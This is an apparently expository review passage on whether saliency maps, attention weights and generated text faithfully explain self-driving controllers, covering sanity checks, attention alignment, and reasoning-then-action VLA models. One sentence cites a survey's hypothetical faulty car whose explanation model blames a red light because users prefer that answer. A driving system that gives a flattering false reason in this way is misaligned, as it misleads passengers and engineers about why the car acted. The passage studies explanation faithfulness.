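A gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output. If a red light is already bright enough to trigger full braking, making it slightly dimmer changes nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the light causes the braking. A gradient can also be large for a region that contributes nothing. In the three-region example, with the attention weights held fixed, the gradient of braking with respect to the brake-light number is 0.6 for the hedge, 0.3 for the car ahead and 0.1 for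 the second car. The hedge scores highest because a brake light there would have the most effect, although there is none. Multiplying each gradient by the actual value of the feature gives the true contributions of 0, 0.9 and 0.1, but this is exact only because the example is linear.

Engineers still use gradient maps to test driver-assistance software. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a testing framework that uses Grad-CAM by default to choose which pixels to blur, cover or brighten. Testers can select the most salient pixels, the least salient ones or an equal number at random. They can also use the random option to check the map, because disturbing the most salient pixels should change the driving more than disturbing random ones.

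### Randomization tests

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the parameter randomization test to detect this. The test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and compares the saliency maps from before and after. The weights can be randomized all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or in one layer at a time while the others stay trained. Randomization destroys what the network learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be showing that learning.

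Their simplest illustration is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). Changing the parameters therefore changes the explanation, as it should. In a second test, they train one network on the correct labels and another on shuffled labels, and again compare the maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's parameters and training data. Both are gradient methods with an extra step that sharpens the map.

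A saliency method may act like an edge detector, which outlines objects in any image without using the network. Road scenes make this hard to notice, since lane markings, vehicles and kerbs have strong edges and are also what a good driver should respond to. *Deep Steering* lists lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley among the key evidence that VisualBackProp found in one image. A randomization test could help show whether the silhouette helps the network steer or was highlighted only because it has a sharp edge.

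*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified the 2018 results, reporting that the outcome of the tests depends on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. Other researchers have applied the tests to new kinds of network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of its image classifier changed greatly after randomization. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's parameters, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region.

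### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention maps concerned text classifiers. The networks in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) read a text, such as a film review, gave each word an attention weight and classified the text from the weighted sum. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) describes these experiments and disputes the conclusion.

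Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and leave-one-out, which deletes a word and records how much the prediction changes. The two measures agreed well with each other, but attention agreed only weakly with either. Then they randomly shuffled the attention weights in trained networks, and the predictions often barely changed. They also searched, text by text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that still gave almost the same prediction, and they usually found some. They argued that if very different weights give the same answer, the original weights cannot faithfully explain it.

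Such a swap can be easy to make. In the three-region example, moving all the weight to the second car gives y = (0, 1), and the self-driving car brakes exactly as before.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component that learned together with the other layers, but Jain and Wallace chose the alternative weights separately from that component. Their search could also adjust many weights to match a single output number, since an average review contains 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention might provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

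They proposed four tests:

- Give every word the same weight and retrain. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention cannot explain much where the network does not need it.
- Train the same network from eight different random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any adversary.
- Use the learned weights in a simpler network that handles each word in isolation. On medical records of possible diabetes patients, this network scored 0.753 with the original attention weights and 0.404 with equal weights, so the weights did contain information about which words matter.
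- Train a whole network to match the original predictions with different attention. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found. In the simpler network they did much worse than the originals on three of four datasets.

Kim and Canny's results allow a rough version of the first test for driving. Their steering error on one dataset was 4.15 degrees without attention and between 4.15 and 4.19 with it. On another, it was 2.58 without and between 2.44 and 2.56 with. The third dataset, a small set of highway recordings, was the only one where attention clearly improved on the same network without it, reducing the error from 1.57 to between 1.18 and 1.25. Kim and Canny present these results as favorable, since the map offers an explanation without reducing accuracy. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's reasoning, the results are also a reason for caution about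 that explanation, because the controller could do nearly as well without the attention weights on two of the three datasets.

For a driving explanation, the comparison with leave-one-out matters more than the alternative attention weights. An engineer wants to know what this controller did with the weights it had, and showing that other weights would have produced the same braking does not answer that question. Leave-one-out removes inputs one at a time and measures how the output changes, so weak agreement with it means that high attention often fails to identify the inputs that affect the output.

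*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) summarizes a related test from 2019 by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of supposed importance and recorded how soon the decision flipped. It flipped sooner when they ranked words by attention weight combined with its gradient than when they used the weight alone. This fits the hedge example, where the weight is misleading until it is combined with the feature's effect.

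### Attention inside a transformer

Those text classifiers and the early driving controllers each had a single attention layer near the output. Most current driving models are built from transformers, which have attention in every layer.

A transformer works on tokens, vectors that each start out representing a patch of an image or a piece of text. In each layer, the network computes a query and a key for every token. A softmax again turns the matches between one token's query and the other tokens' keys into weights, and the token takes in a weighted sum of information from the others. Several heads, each with its own set of queries and keys, do this in parallel. The next layer repeats the process with the updated tokens.

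After the first layer, a token carries information from other patches as well as its own. Suppose the token for a stretch of road takes in information from the token for a red light in an early layer. In the last layer, the planner gives the road token a high weight, and the car brakes. The final attention map highlights the road, although the information came from the light.

A single model also produces many attention maps. The planner in *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has three layers with eight heads each, and eight queries for the car's future positions. That makes 192 sets of weights for one trajectory, and the planner is small by current standards. Panda and colleagues report that Alpamayo 1 has 27 blocks in its vision encoder, 36 layers in its language model and 36 in the component that produces the trajectory. Its language model processes 3,006 tokens, 180 of them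 for each camera image. A single published picture from such a model shows either one head in one layer or an average over several, and an average can hide a head that matters.

Even one set of attention weights is hard to interpret. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares explanation methods for text models, notes two known problems with raw transformer weights. Some differences between weights cancel out and leave the output unchanged, and a large weight on a short vector may contribute less than a small weight on a long one. The paper also cites researchers who question the need to make attention faithful when saliency methods already exist.

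Researchers still publish attention maps as evidence. *Latent-WAM* (2026) compares two versions of a driving model, one of which also learned from a model of 3D geometry. It reports that the version with this extra training focuses its attention more on lane markings and drivable areas, while the other scatters attention over the background. The maps show that the extra training changed the attention weights. The new pattern is plausible, in that it looks sensible to a human driver, but testing whether it affects the trajectory requires an intervention.

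### Interventions on current driving models

Zhang and colleagues carried out such an intervention. Their system combines features from a vision-language model and a geometry model on a grid of 1,530 cells across three cameras, and a transformer planner reads the grid. They took the 5% of cells with the highest attention, replaced their features in every layer with the average feature from the same camera, and recomputed the trajectory. Its positions moved by 0.717 metres on average. Replacing the same number of random cells moved them by 0.066 metres, and replacing the 5% with the lowest attention moved them by 0.0009 metres.

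Attention in this planner is therefore a good guide to which cells it uses. The lowest figure also suggests that Kim and colleagues' claim about unattended regions can be nearly right, at least for the cells with the least weight. But the test covered only 12 scenes, and a cell may hold information about more than its own part of the image. Before the planner receives the cells, a large language model processes them together with the route command and the car's recent motion. Replacing the cell over a traffic light may therefore also remove information about other objects.

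Another approach changes the attention itself. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) uses an object detector to find the tokens that cover a chosen road user in Alpamayo-R1, adds a bias to their attention scores without altering the trained weights, and measures whether the trajectory changes. The paper does not claim that the new trajectory is better driving. It also argues that when such a change seems to affect one part of a model but not another, researchers should first check that it reached both. Otherwise, an explanation component could appear independent of attention only because the altered scores never reached it.

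Panda and colleagues erased objects from the image and measured how much Alpamayo 1's internal state changed at the last token before the trajectory component takes over. This token would be a natural place to read off a single attention map. In about 17% of cases, it changed less than the median while the trajectory's accuracy changed more than the median. The researchers conclude that some of the objects' influence on the trajectory bypasses the token.

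The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. If the two changes were unrelated, splitting both at the median would put 25% of cases in this group, so 17% means that the token does carry some of the influence. The next component also greatly amplifies small differences, so a change that looks negligible at the token may still have moved the path. Random sampling adds noise. When the researchers reran the test with other random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked in the top three for influence stayed there. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on attention from any one token.

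Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, do not use attention weights because, they argue, attention in planners with many components may not correspond to the image regions that matter. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions and search for a set from which the planner produces nearly the same trajectory as it does from the full images, but a very different one when it receives only the remaining regions. This search ranks all the regions and produces a saliency map.

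Two tests evaluated the maps on three driving planners. The insertion test starts with the images hidden and reveals regions in order of rank. If the map is good, this quickly restores the original trajectory. The deletion test hides regions in the same order, which quickly disrupts the trajectory if the map is good. The new method scored between 0.77 and 0.78 on insertion, where higher is better, and between 0.11 and 0.21 on deletion, where lower is better. RISE, an older method that hides random sets of regions and averages the effects, scored 0.59 to 0.74 on insertion and 0.25 to 0.42 on deletion. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its search optimizes almost the same quantities that the tests measure.

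Yang and colleagues also found that when a map was concentrated in a few regions or cameras, the planned trajectory was more likely to overlap with another road user. Three measures of concentration together separated these trajectories from safe ones with a score of about 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measures of the number and layout of visible objects scored between 0.55 and 0.64.

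These maps are slow to compute because the search has to run the planner again for each set of regions. One sample took between 174 and 1,270 seconds, depending on the planner. That is fast enough for an engineer investigating a crash, but too slow for a car that has to explain its braking to a passenger. Attention weights are available as soon as the controller acts, which helps explain why designers of explanation systems still use them.

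## Training the explanation to look where the controller looks

Kim and colleagues built their 2018 text generator around the controller's attention map. If the map shows which parts of the scene influenced a decision to brake, a generator that draws on the same parts should produce reasons connected with that decision. They call the method attention alignment. To their knowledge, nobody had previously tried to justify a real-time controller's decisions by combining attention with language.

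### A frozen controller and a text generator

Kim and colleagues first trained the controller on recordings of human driving and froze its weights. After that, they trained the generator on the descriptions and justifications that crowd workers had written for BDD-X. The car would drive the same way with the generator switched off, so the text may identify the cause of a manoeuvre but never contributes to it.

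The generator is a recurrent network, which produces one word at a time and keeps a memory of the words so far. It works as follows:

1. In each frame, attention reduces the image to one list of 64 numbers, as in the controller.
2. The controller's predicted acceleration and change of course join this list.
3. Before each word, a further attention layer assigns weights to the frames, so that the generator can draw more on the moment when a light changed, for example.
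4. The generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and adds the chosen word to its memory.

The generator writes the description and the justification as a single sequence, with a marker between them. When it starts the justification, it already has the predicted acceleration and has usually written something like "the car slows down". Both make some reasons much more likely than others before the image adds any information.

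The weights over regions stay the same for every word of the sentence. As the generator goes from "light" to "red", it can shift weight between frames but not between regions of a frame. Alignment can therefore link a whole sentence to some regions of the image, but it can't link an individual word such as "light" to the region that shows the light.

### Strong and weak alignment

Under strong alignment, the generator receives the 64 numbers that the controller's attention produced and has no attention map of its own. If the controller gives almost no weight to a region containing a pedestrian, the pedestrian is almost absent from the generator's input as well as the controller's.

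Under weak alignment, the generator computes its own attention map over the same feature vectors, and training penalizes any difference from the controller's map. The rationalizing generator also computes its own map but is trained without this penalty, so it serves as the unaligned comparison.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another when both sum to one. If cᵢ is the controller's weight for region i and gᵢ is the generator's, then

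D = Σ cᵢ × ln(cᵢ / gᵢ)

Suppose an image has three regions, with controller weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and generator weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Then

D = 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.1) = 0.877 − 0.251 + 0 = 0.63

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. If training changes the generator's weights to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence drops to about 0.03, and it reaches zero when the maps are identical. The program sums the divergence over all frames, multiplies it by a constant λₐ, which was 10 in the experiments, and adds the result to the loss for wrong words. Because the controller is frozen, training can change only the generator's map.

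The measure is not symmetrical. Suppose the controller gives 0.98 of its weight to a traffic light, 0.01 to the car ahead and 0.01 to the rest of the scene, while the generator's weights are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The penalty is 0.62. Swapping the two maps, so that the controller attends to both objects and the generator almost ignores the car, raises the penalty to 1.57. Weak alignment therefore penalizes the generator more for missing what the controller attends to than for attending to what the controller ignores. A generator can still base its sentence on a car that received 1% of the controller's attention if the sentence matches the human-written one well enough to make up for the penalty.

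Kim and colleagues give no figure for how closely the two maps matched after training. They show them side by side for selected clips.

### Sparser maps and less accurate driving

A map with weight scattered all over the image is hard to read and gives a generator little guidance. Kim and colleagues therefore added a term to the controller's own training loss that penalizes the entropy of its attention map:

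H = −Σ cᵢ × ln cᵢ

Entropy is highest when the weights are equal, at 5.48 for 240 regions, and falls to zero when one region has all the weight. The penalty is this entropy multiplied by a constant λ_c, and a larger λ_c pushes the controller towards sparser maps. The driving also gets less accurate, because reducing entropy conflicts with matching the human driver.

| λ_c | Mean error in acceleration (m/s²) | Mean error in change of course (degrees) |
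|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 |
| 1000 | 5.02 | 6.94 |

The acceleration error is 17% higher at a λ_c of 100 than with no penalty, and more than twice as high at 1000. Steering worsens much less. If the stated unit is right, even the lowest acceleration error is about as large as the deceleration in ordinary braking, so none of these controllers predicts human braking well.

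The controller drove most accurately with a λ_c of 0, but the explanations were best with a λ_c of 100. Using one controller to drive and another to supply the attention map would not solve this conflict, because the text would then be about a controller that isn't driving the car.

An attention map also leaves out some of the controller's inputs. It covers only the image, while the controller also receives the car's motion and navigational information as numbers. If the car slows mainly because of its speed reading, the map can't show that, however sparse it is.

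### Scores against human-written reasons

Kim and colleagues compared the generated justifications with the crowd workers' sentences using CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr that also penalizes repetition and differences in length. They report one score for each setting and don't report how much the scores varied between training runs.

| Generator | λ_c = 0 | λ_c = 10 | λ_c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 61.99 | not run | not run |
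| Strongly aligned | 62.24 | 63.36 | 66.09 |
| Weakly aligned | 64.19 | 68.56 | 69.52 |

With no entropy penalty, the unaligned generator scored 61.99. Weak alignment added 2.2 points and strong alignment a quarter of a point. The best weakly aligned generator scored 69.52, but the other 5.3 points came with a controller whose attention maps were sparser. Kim and colleagues ran no unaligned generator at that setting, so the full 7.5-point difference can't be attributed to alignment.

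The gain from sparsity might depend entirely on alignment, which passes that sparsity on to the generator. But the entropy penalty also changes how the controller encodes images and what acceleration it predicts, and every generator uses both, so an unaligned generator at a λ_c of 100 might have improved as well.

Giving the generator the predicted controls seems to have helped more than alignment did. A standard video-captioning network with spatial and temporal attention, but without the controller's outputs, scored 52.74, about 9 points below the unaligned generator. The networks differ in other ways too, so the controls may not explain the whole gap.

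A later comparison casts doubt on whether this score measures any connection with a controller. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) used the same dataset to train a captioning network that had no link to a controller. The network was a transformer, which is a more powerful design than the 2018 generator, and it scored 70.1. A network that only describes road video can match the best aligned generator because CIDEr-D is higher when an explanation gives the reason a human onlooker would give.

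The scores also proved hard to reproduce. Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze (*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving*, 2023) rebuilt the strongly aligned model and trained it on the 70% of BDD-X they could still obtain. Its justifications scored 0.33 BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, against about 7 in the original work, and none of the sentences they inspected was completely correct. One sample read "the car is driving forward the" and "because the road is". The two teams used different scoring software and different amounts of data, so the gap doesn't show that the original figures were wrong.

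Kühn and colleagues then trained the same design on SAX, a set of 491 driving sequences from London. Its labels combine annotators' judgements with commentary the driver gave while driving, written in sentences with a fixed structure and a vocabulary of only 34 words. The BLEU score for justifications rose to 41.11. They suggest that the labels may be more realistic and that uniform sentences are easier to learn. The second reason alone would be enough to raise BLEU, which measures word overlap. On BDD-X, their changes to the generator, which penalized malformed sentences and added a prediction of each word's part of speech, raised the score from 0.33 to 2.53. All their versions were strongly aligned, so the work tests the design as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

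### Ratings by human judges

Kim and colleagues also had people rate the output on 250 randomly chosen clips. Three judges rated each justification without its description, and it counted as correct if at least two found no error. The weakly aligned generator was correct on 66.0% of the clips, the unaligned one on 64.0% and the strongly aligned one on 62.4%.

With 250 clips, the standard error of a percentage p is

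√(p × (1 − p) / 250)

which is about 3 percentage points for all three. The gap between weak alignment and no alignment is 2 points, or five clips. Because the generators were explaining the same clips, the uncertainty in the gap could be smaller than these separate errors suggest. But even if the two verdicts differed on only those five clips, all in favour of weak alignment, chance would produce such a one-sided split about one time in 16. The ratings don't show that alignment in either form made the justifications better or worse.

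Descriptions were correct more than 90% of the time in all three systems. About a third of the justifications failed even a test of plausibility, although the generators had information about how the car was moving.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment scored low because a controller may give weight to a place where a stop sign could have been, which may confuse a generator that has to use exactly the same evidence. If they are right, strong alignment scored lower because it passed on more of what the controller attended to, while the looser form could depart from that and use what a person would mention. A low rating from onlookers doesn't show whether the generator followed the controller badly or accurately followed a controller that attended to odd places.

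### A matching map and a wrong reason

The generator can give the wrong reason even when its attention map is identical to the controller's and the KL penalty is zero. Suppose a traffic light hangs just above a braking car, and one region of the map covers both. The controller gives this region most of its weight, but its later layers respond only to the brake lights. The generator receives information about both objects. If crowd workers usually wrote "because the light is red" for similar scenes, the generator learns to produce that sentence here too.

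Maps of human attention have the same ambiguity. In *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model*, Hamid, Akbar and colleagues (2025) point out that a heat map of a driver's gaze doesn't show which object the driver is monitoring or why.

Some causes of a car's actions aren't confined to one region of the image. In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a faulty car that stops whenever it rains, with a separate explanation model that has learned to blame a red light because users prefer that answer. Rain covers the whole view, so the controller's attention map would give little sign of it to an explanation generator trained to align with that map.

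Explanations that cite the absence of something are a more common difficulty. The word "clear" occurs 3,660 times in the BDD-X justifications, nearly as often as "red", and typical ones are that the road is clear or that there are no other cars in the lane. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the controller attends to neighbouring vehicles and lane markings, and the explanation is "because traffic is moving freely". That is a fair summary of the scene, but whether it is the controller's reason for driving on depends on what the controller would do if a car blocked the lane, which an attention map of the open road can't show.

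Kim and colleagues accept that their training sentences are rationalizations, and describe the better scores as a gain in plausibility "from a human perspective". They also concede that bright regions in unfiltered attention maps, the kind they used for alignment, may have no causal effect on the controller. An aligned generator may therefore base its explanation on, say, a hedge that the controller attends to but doesn't use. This is hard to reconcile with their argument for alignment elsewhere in the paper, that the attended regions have "a direct influence" on the controller's output.

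Two experiments would have been more informative about alignment than the scores are. The first is to align a generator with the wrong map, such as a map from another clip or a fixed patch in the middle of the road. If its CIDEr-D score were just as high, the benefit would come from having a compact map rather than this controller's map in particular. The second is to attach generators to two controllers that brake for different things and check whether the justifications differ accordingly.

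### Later uses of aligned and supervised attention

In 2019, Kim, Misu and colleagues reused the KL penalty on a controller that accepts advice such as "there is a pedestrian crossing". They wanted the controller to attend to such objects even when nobody mentions them, so the penalty pulls its attention map without advice towards its map with advice. This controller was not frozen, so the penalty could change how the car drives. In tests without advice, the driving became slightly more like a human's, with the median speed error falling from 3.55 to 3.36 km/h and the median steering error from 4.01 to 3.96 degrees. They compared the attention maps only by eye, in a few example scenes, and a small average gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the car slows for the pedestrian in any of those scenes.

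Kim, Moon and colleagues returned to generating text and to a shared map, as in strong alignment. They replaced the controller's simple image network with one already trained to label every pixel of a street scene, and used an object detector to give all parts of an object the same feature vector. If the detector finds both a traffic light and the car below it, they occupy separate patches of the map. This reduces but does not remove the ambiguity over which object the map refers to, because the network still mixes information from neighbouring areas before the detector's outlines are applied.

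Their system scored 98.2 on CIDEr-D, far above the 2018 generators. The better image network, the detector and the shared attention all changed at once, so the effect of sharing attention can't be separated from the rest. The system attended mostly to the road, the visible part of its own car and pedestrian areas, whereas an older controller attended most to buildings, road and sky. Twenty judges reported slightly more trust in the system when they could see its maps and sentences.

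Kim, Moon and colleagues trained this model's controller and generator together, unlike those of the 2018 model, so the human-written reasons also shaped where the controller attends. They count this as an advantage because it encourages attention to stop signs, lights and pedestrians. It also makes the attention map weaker as independent evidence for the text. If the map highlights a pedestrian and the sentence mentions one, both may result from training on the crowd workers' reasons, and the braking could still depend on something else.

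Models of human gaze use similar arrangements. According to *FSDAM* (2025), the LLada model, trained on the W³DA gaze dataset, produces its attention map and its text through a shared attention module, much as in strong alignment. FSDAM keeps separate pathways for gaze and captions and links them with an alignment loss only during training, which is closer to weak alignment. It needs 90 training samples. Both models predict where a person would look and why, but they have no controller whose behaviour the text could explain.

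*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) links words to the image within the text that a vision-language model writes as it plans a path. The model names an object, adds a reference to one patch of the image, writes a short plan and then lists the car's future positions. The reference is a special token that stands for the patch and feeds its visual features back into the model. Human annotators chose the object and marked its location in 13.1% of the training scenes.

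Liu and colleagues scored the model's driving on 12,146 recorded scenes from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. The model scored 88.9, and a version that reasoned in text alone scored 87.6. After further training by trial and reward, the scores rose to 91.1 and 90.2. Part of the benefit came from the image features. When they replaced these features with a code that gave only the patch's position, the score before reward training fell to 88.6.

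These figures compare separately trained models, so they show that learning to point at objects improves planning on average, but not that the path in a given scene depends on the patch the model selects. The final training stage also gives no reward for naming the right object, only for the driving score, although a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. A tester could check whether the pointing matters in a particular scene by replacing the reference to a pedestrian with a reference to an empty stretch of pavement and measuring how far the planned path moves.

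## Driving models built on language models

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. The order of the output therefore decides whether an explanation can influence the driving. Let x stand for the inputs, r for the text and a for the action. A model that writes first and acts afterwards follows

p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

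The last term, p(a | x, r), contains both r and x, so the action can depend on the text and also directly on the images. If p(a | x, r) is the same for every r, the reasons the model writes have no effect on its driving. A model that acts first follows p(a | x) × p(r | x, a), so its text cannot affect that action. Kim and colleagues' 2018 system worked this way, because a frozen controller set the acceleration before the generator produced any text.

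### Text beside or after the action

*ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) connects one video encoder to two output networks. The encoder is a transformer that turns a clip from the front camera into feature vectors. One network uses these vectors to write a description and a justification, and the other uses them to output the car's speed and course in each frame after the first. Training on BDD-X minimizes the sum of two losses, the squared error in speed and course and the error in predicting words hidden in the human-written sentences. Both losses adjust the encoder, so its features have to serve both tasks.

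This links the text to the controls less closely than attention alignment does. The text network isn't trained to use the same features as the control network, and it doesn't receive the predicted controls. At a red light with a braking car ahead, the control network can rely on the brake lights while the text gives the traffic light as the reason. Each network can also run alone, so turning off the text network doesn't change the controls.

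ADAPT's control network estimates speeds for the same frames that it receives. Those frames already show how the car moved, so the network isn't really a controller either. To drive a car, it would have to output the braking before the braking appears on camera.

ADAPT's justifications scored 102.6 on CIDEr, against 69.5 for Kim and colleagues' weakly aligned generator. Without the control task, ADAPT scored 89.7, so learning to estimate speed and course helped the text. (The paper's prose puts this gain at 7.2 points, but its table shows 12.9.) A version that wrote justifications without descriptions scored 94.4. Human judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's justifications and 66.0% of the weakly aligned generator's, but these percentages aren't comparable because ADAPT's judges read each justification next to the human-written description, while the 2018 judges had no description.

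In *DriveGPT4*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the separate output networks with a large language model, Meta's LLaMA 2. An image encoder turns eight frames from the front camera into tokens. The prompt adds the car's current speed, the length of the clip and a question. The model gives all its output as text, including the car's next speed and turning angle, which it writes in ordinary digits.

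Its training had two stages. First, a small connecting layer was trained on about 1.3 million captioned images and videos on general subjects to translate image features into a form the language model could use. Then the connecting layer and the language model were trained together on 223,000 general examples and 56,000 about driving. Of the driving examples, 16,000 are BDD-X labels turned into answers to questions. ChatGPT wrote the other 40,000 from the BDD-X sentences, the recorded controls and a list of objects found by a detector, without seeing the video.

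In one example, the car approaches a traffic light at 2.15 metres per second. Asked a series of questions, DriveGPT4 answers in turn that the car slows down to a stop, that the light ahead became red, and that the next speed will be 2.09 metres per second. The earlier answers could influence the predicted speed only if they stay in the prompt, and Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they do.

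DriveGPT4's reported CIDEr score for justifications is 98.71, against 80.00 for ADAPT. ADAPT's score is about 23 points lower than in its own paper, perhaps because it received eight frames here instead of its usual 32. DriveGPT4 also predicted the next speed with an error of 1.30 metres per second, against 3.02 for ADAPT. But DriveGPT4's prompt contains the current speed, which ADAPT has to work out from the video. In the red-light example, repeating the current speed would have differed from DriveGPT4's answer by only 0.06.

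*RAG-Driver* (2024) retrieves similar examples and adds them to the model's prompt. The model outputs control signals, a description and a justification, and the paper reports that it works in unfamiliar environments without further training. The retrieved examples could also supply the wording of the justification. If most of them mention a red light, the model may mention one too, regardless of what determined its control signals.

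The British company Wayve built LINGO-1 to comment on driving and LINGO-2 to both comment and drive. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) quotes Wayve's claim that LINGO-2 was the first closed-loop model of its kind tested on public roads. "Closed-loop" means the model's outputs move the car and so change what its cameras record next. A closed-loop test is much harder than predicting the car's next speed in a recording, but it doesn't show whether the commentary affected the steering.

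Some current models still generate an action before their reasoning. *AUGUstus* (2026) describes one that does this so that the car doesn't have to wait for the text. The model is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it tries various outputs and training favours those that earn a higher score. Its reasoning scores higher when it serves the planning, and the paper reports that this improves the actions as well. Learning to write reasons can therefore change how the model later drives, because both tasks share one network, but in any particular scene the model finishes generating the action before it starts the explanation.

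### Reasoning and action in one sequence

Most VLA models instead generate reasoning tokens before action tokens, according to *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which says that the role of the reasoning in the decision "remains underexplored".

Waymo's EMMA, an early example, builds on Google's Gemini model and writes the planned trajectory as text. Any reasoning it writes first is part of the same text. In *ORION*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that language models are not well suited to numerical reasoning, and that a model that writes a single answer cannot reflect the uncertainty in human planning, where several paths may be reasonable.

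In *AutoVLA*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that existing VLA models often output physically impossible actions or reason at unnecessary length. *AutoVLA* generates reasoning and action in a single sequence and represents the action with special tokens instead of digits. According to *AutoVLA-D* (2026), a later model that handles trajectories differently, each of these tokens stands for a short movement with a forward distance, a sideways distance and a change of heading. The tokens come from a fixed list, or codebook, made by grouping similar movements.

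Suppose each token covers half a second and AutoVLA is approaching the red light with the braking car ahead. It might write that the light is red and the car should stop, and then choose tokens for straight movements of 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres. Adding these up gives a trajectory with points 4, 7, 9 and 10 metres ahead.

Each movement token can depend on the written reason, but information about the brake lights has other ways to reach it:

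- The movement token can attend directly to the image tokens that show the brake lights.
- It can pick up the information from the internal states of the reasoning tokens. The state at the word "red" draws on the image as well as on the word, so it can carry information about the brake lights although no word mentions them.
- Once the first movement token is a short one, the next tokens can continue the slowdown from that alone.

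AutoVLA can also skip the reasoning and output movement tokens directly, which saves time. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports that AutoVLA's delay is 9.31 seconds when it writes positions as text and 3.95 seconds when it uses movement tokens. Reinforcement learning cuts this to 1.31 seconds, during which a car at 10 metres per second travels 13 metres. When the model skips the reasoning, there is no text that could have influenced the trajectory, so any explanation for a passenger has to be produced afterwards.

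### ORION's planning token

In ORION, by Fu and colleagues from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, a language model answers questions about the scene and then produces one special token for planning. A separate planner turns this token into a trajectory, so the language model does not handle numbers at all.

The images first pass through a module that compresses them into scene tokens. It also keeps a memory of up to 16 earlier frames, from which it produces history tokens. The language model receives both along with a question, and generates an answer such as "the car should stop because the light is red". The planning token s then follows the distribution

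s ~ p(s | scene, history, question, answer)

The planner receives only s. It outputs six trajectories, one for each possible navigation command, such as turning left.

Everything about the scene therefore has to pass through a single planning token, but that token can carry information the answer doesn't mention. It is a long list of numbers that can encode the state of the traffic light, the distance to the car ahead and much else. The scene tokens feed into it directly, so brake lights in the current image can affect the trajectory even if the answer mentions only the traffic light. The history tokens also feed into it and can carry earlier events, such as the car ahead beginning to brake a second ago. So do the internal states of the answer's words, as in AutoVLA.

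Fu and colleagues write that ORION aligns the "reasoning space" with the "action space". In training, one network turns the planning token into a probability distribution, another does the same with the recorded trajectory, and a KL penalty reduces the difference between the two. This makes the planning token predictive of the trajectory. The penalty does not apply to the answer, which the model learns to give through separate training on text that Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, wrote for the training scenes. An answer could cite the traffic light as the reason for an action while the planning token encoded only the brake lights, and the penalty would not change.

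In the CARLA driving simulator, ORION completed 54.62% of 220 short test routes within the time allowed, 19.61 percentage points more than the best earlier method. This is evidence that the design drives well, but ORION differs from its competitors in many ways, so the result doesn't show how much the answers contributed.

### Alpamayo's cached states

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also have a separate component for trajectories, but it has access to far more than one token. *Alpamayo-R1* orders its sequence as images, recent motion, reasoning, then trajectory. The reasoning is a chain of causation, typically a sentence or so stating a decision and its causes. It takes 40 tokens in NVIDIA's timing tests.

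The language model also learns to generate the trajectory, as 128 tokens that give an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds. Generating these tokens takes 222 milliseconds, which is too slow for use on the road. The car instead uses the trajectory from a smaller transformer called the action expert, which takes less than 9 milliseconds.

The action expert works by flow matching, a form of diffusion. It starts from random controls and moves them towards sensible ones in small steps:

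new controls = current controls + step size × v

where v is the direction that the network predicts from the current controls, the inputs and the reasoning. In training, the target for v is the recorded control minus the random starting value. If a driver braked at −2 metres per second squared and the random start is +1, the target is −3. Ten steps of 0.1 × (−3) then lead from +1 to −2. A different random start can lead to a different plan, so the model can offer several trajectories for one scene.

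To predict v, the action expert attends to the language model's cache. This is a store of vectors, called keys and values, that the language model computes for every token in every layer and keeps so that later tokens can attend to them. At the red light, the cache contains the words of the reasoning trace in the form of these vectors. But it also offers the action expert three ways around the words:

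- The vectors for the image tokens carry information about the red light and the brake lights directly.
- The vectors for the reasoning tokens carry information from the image that the words leave out.
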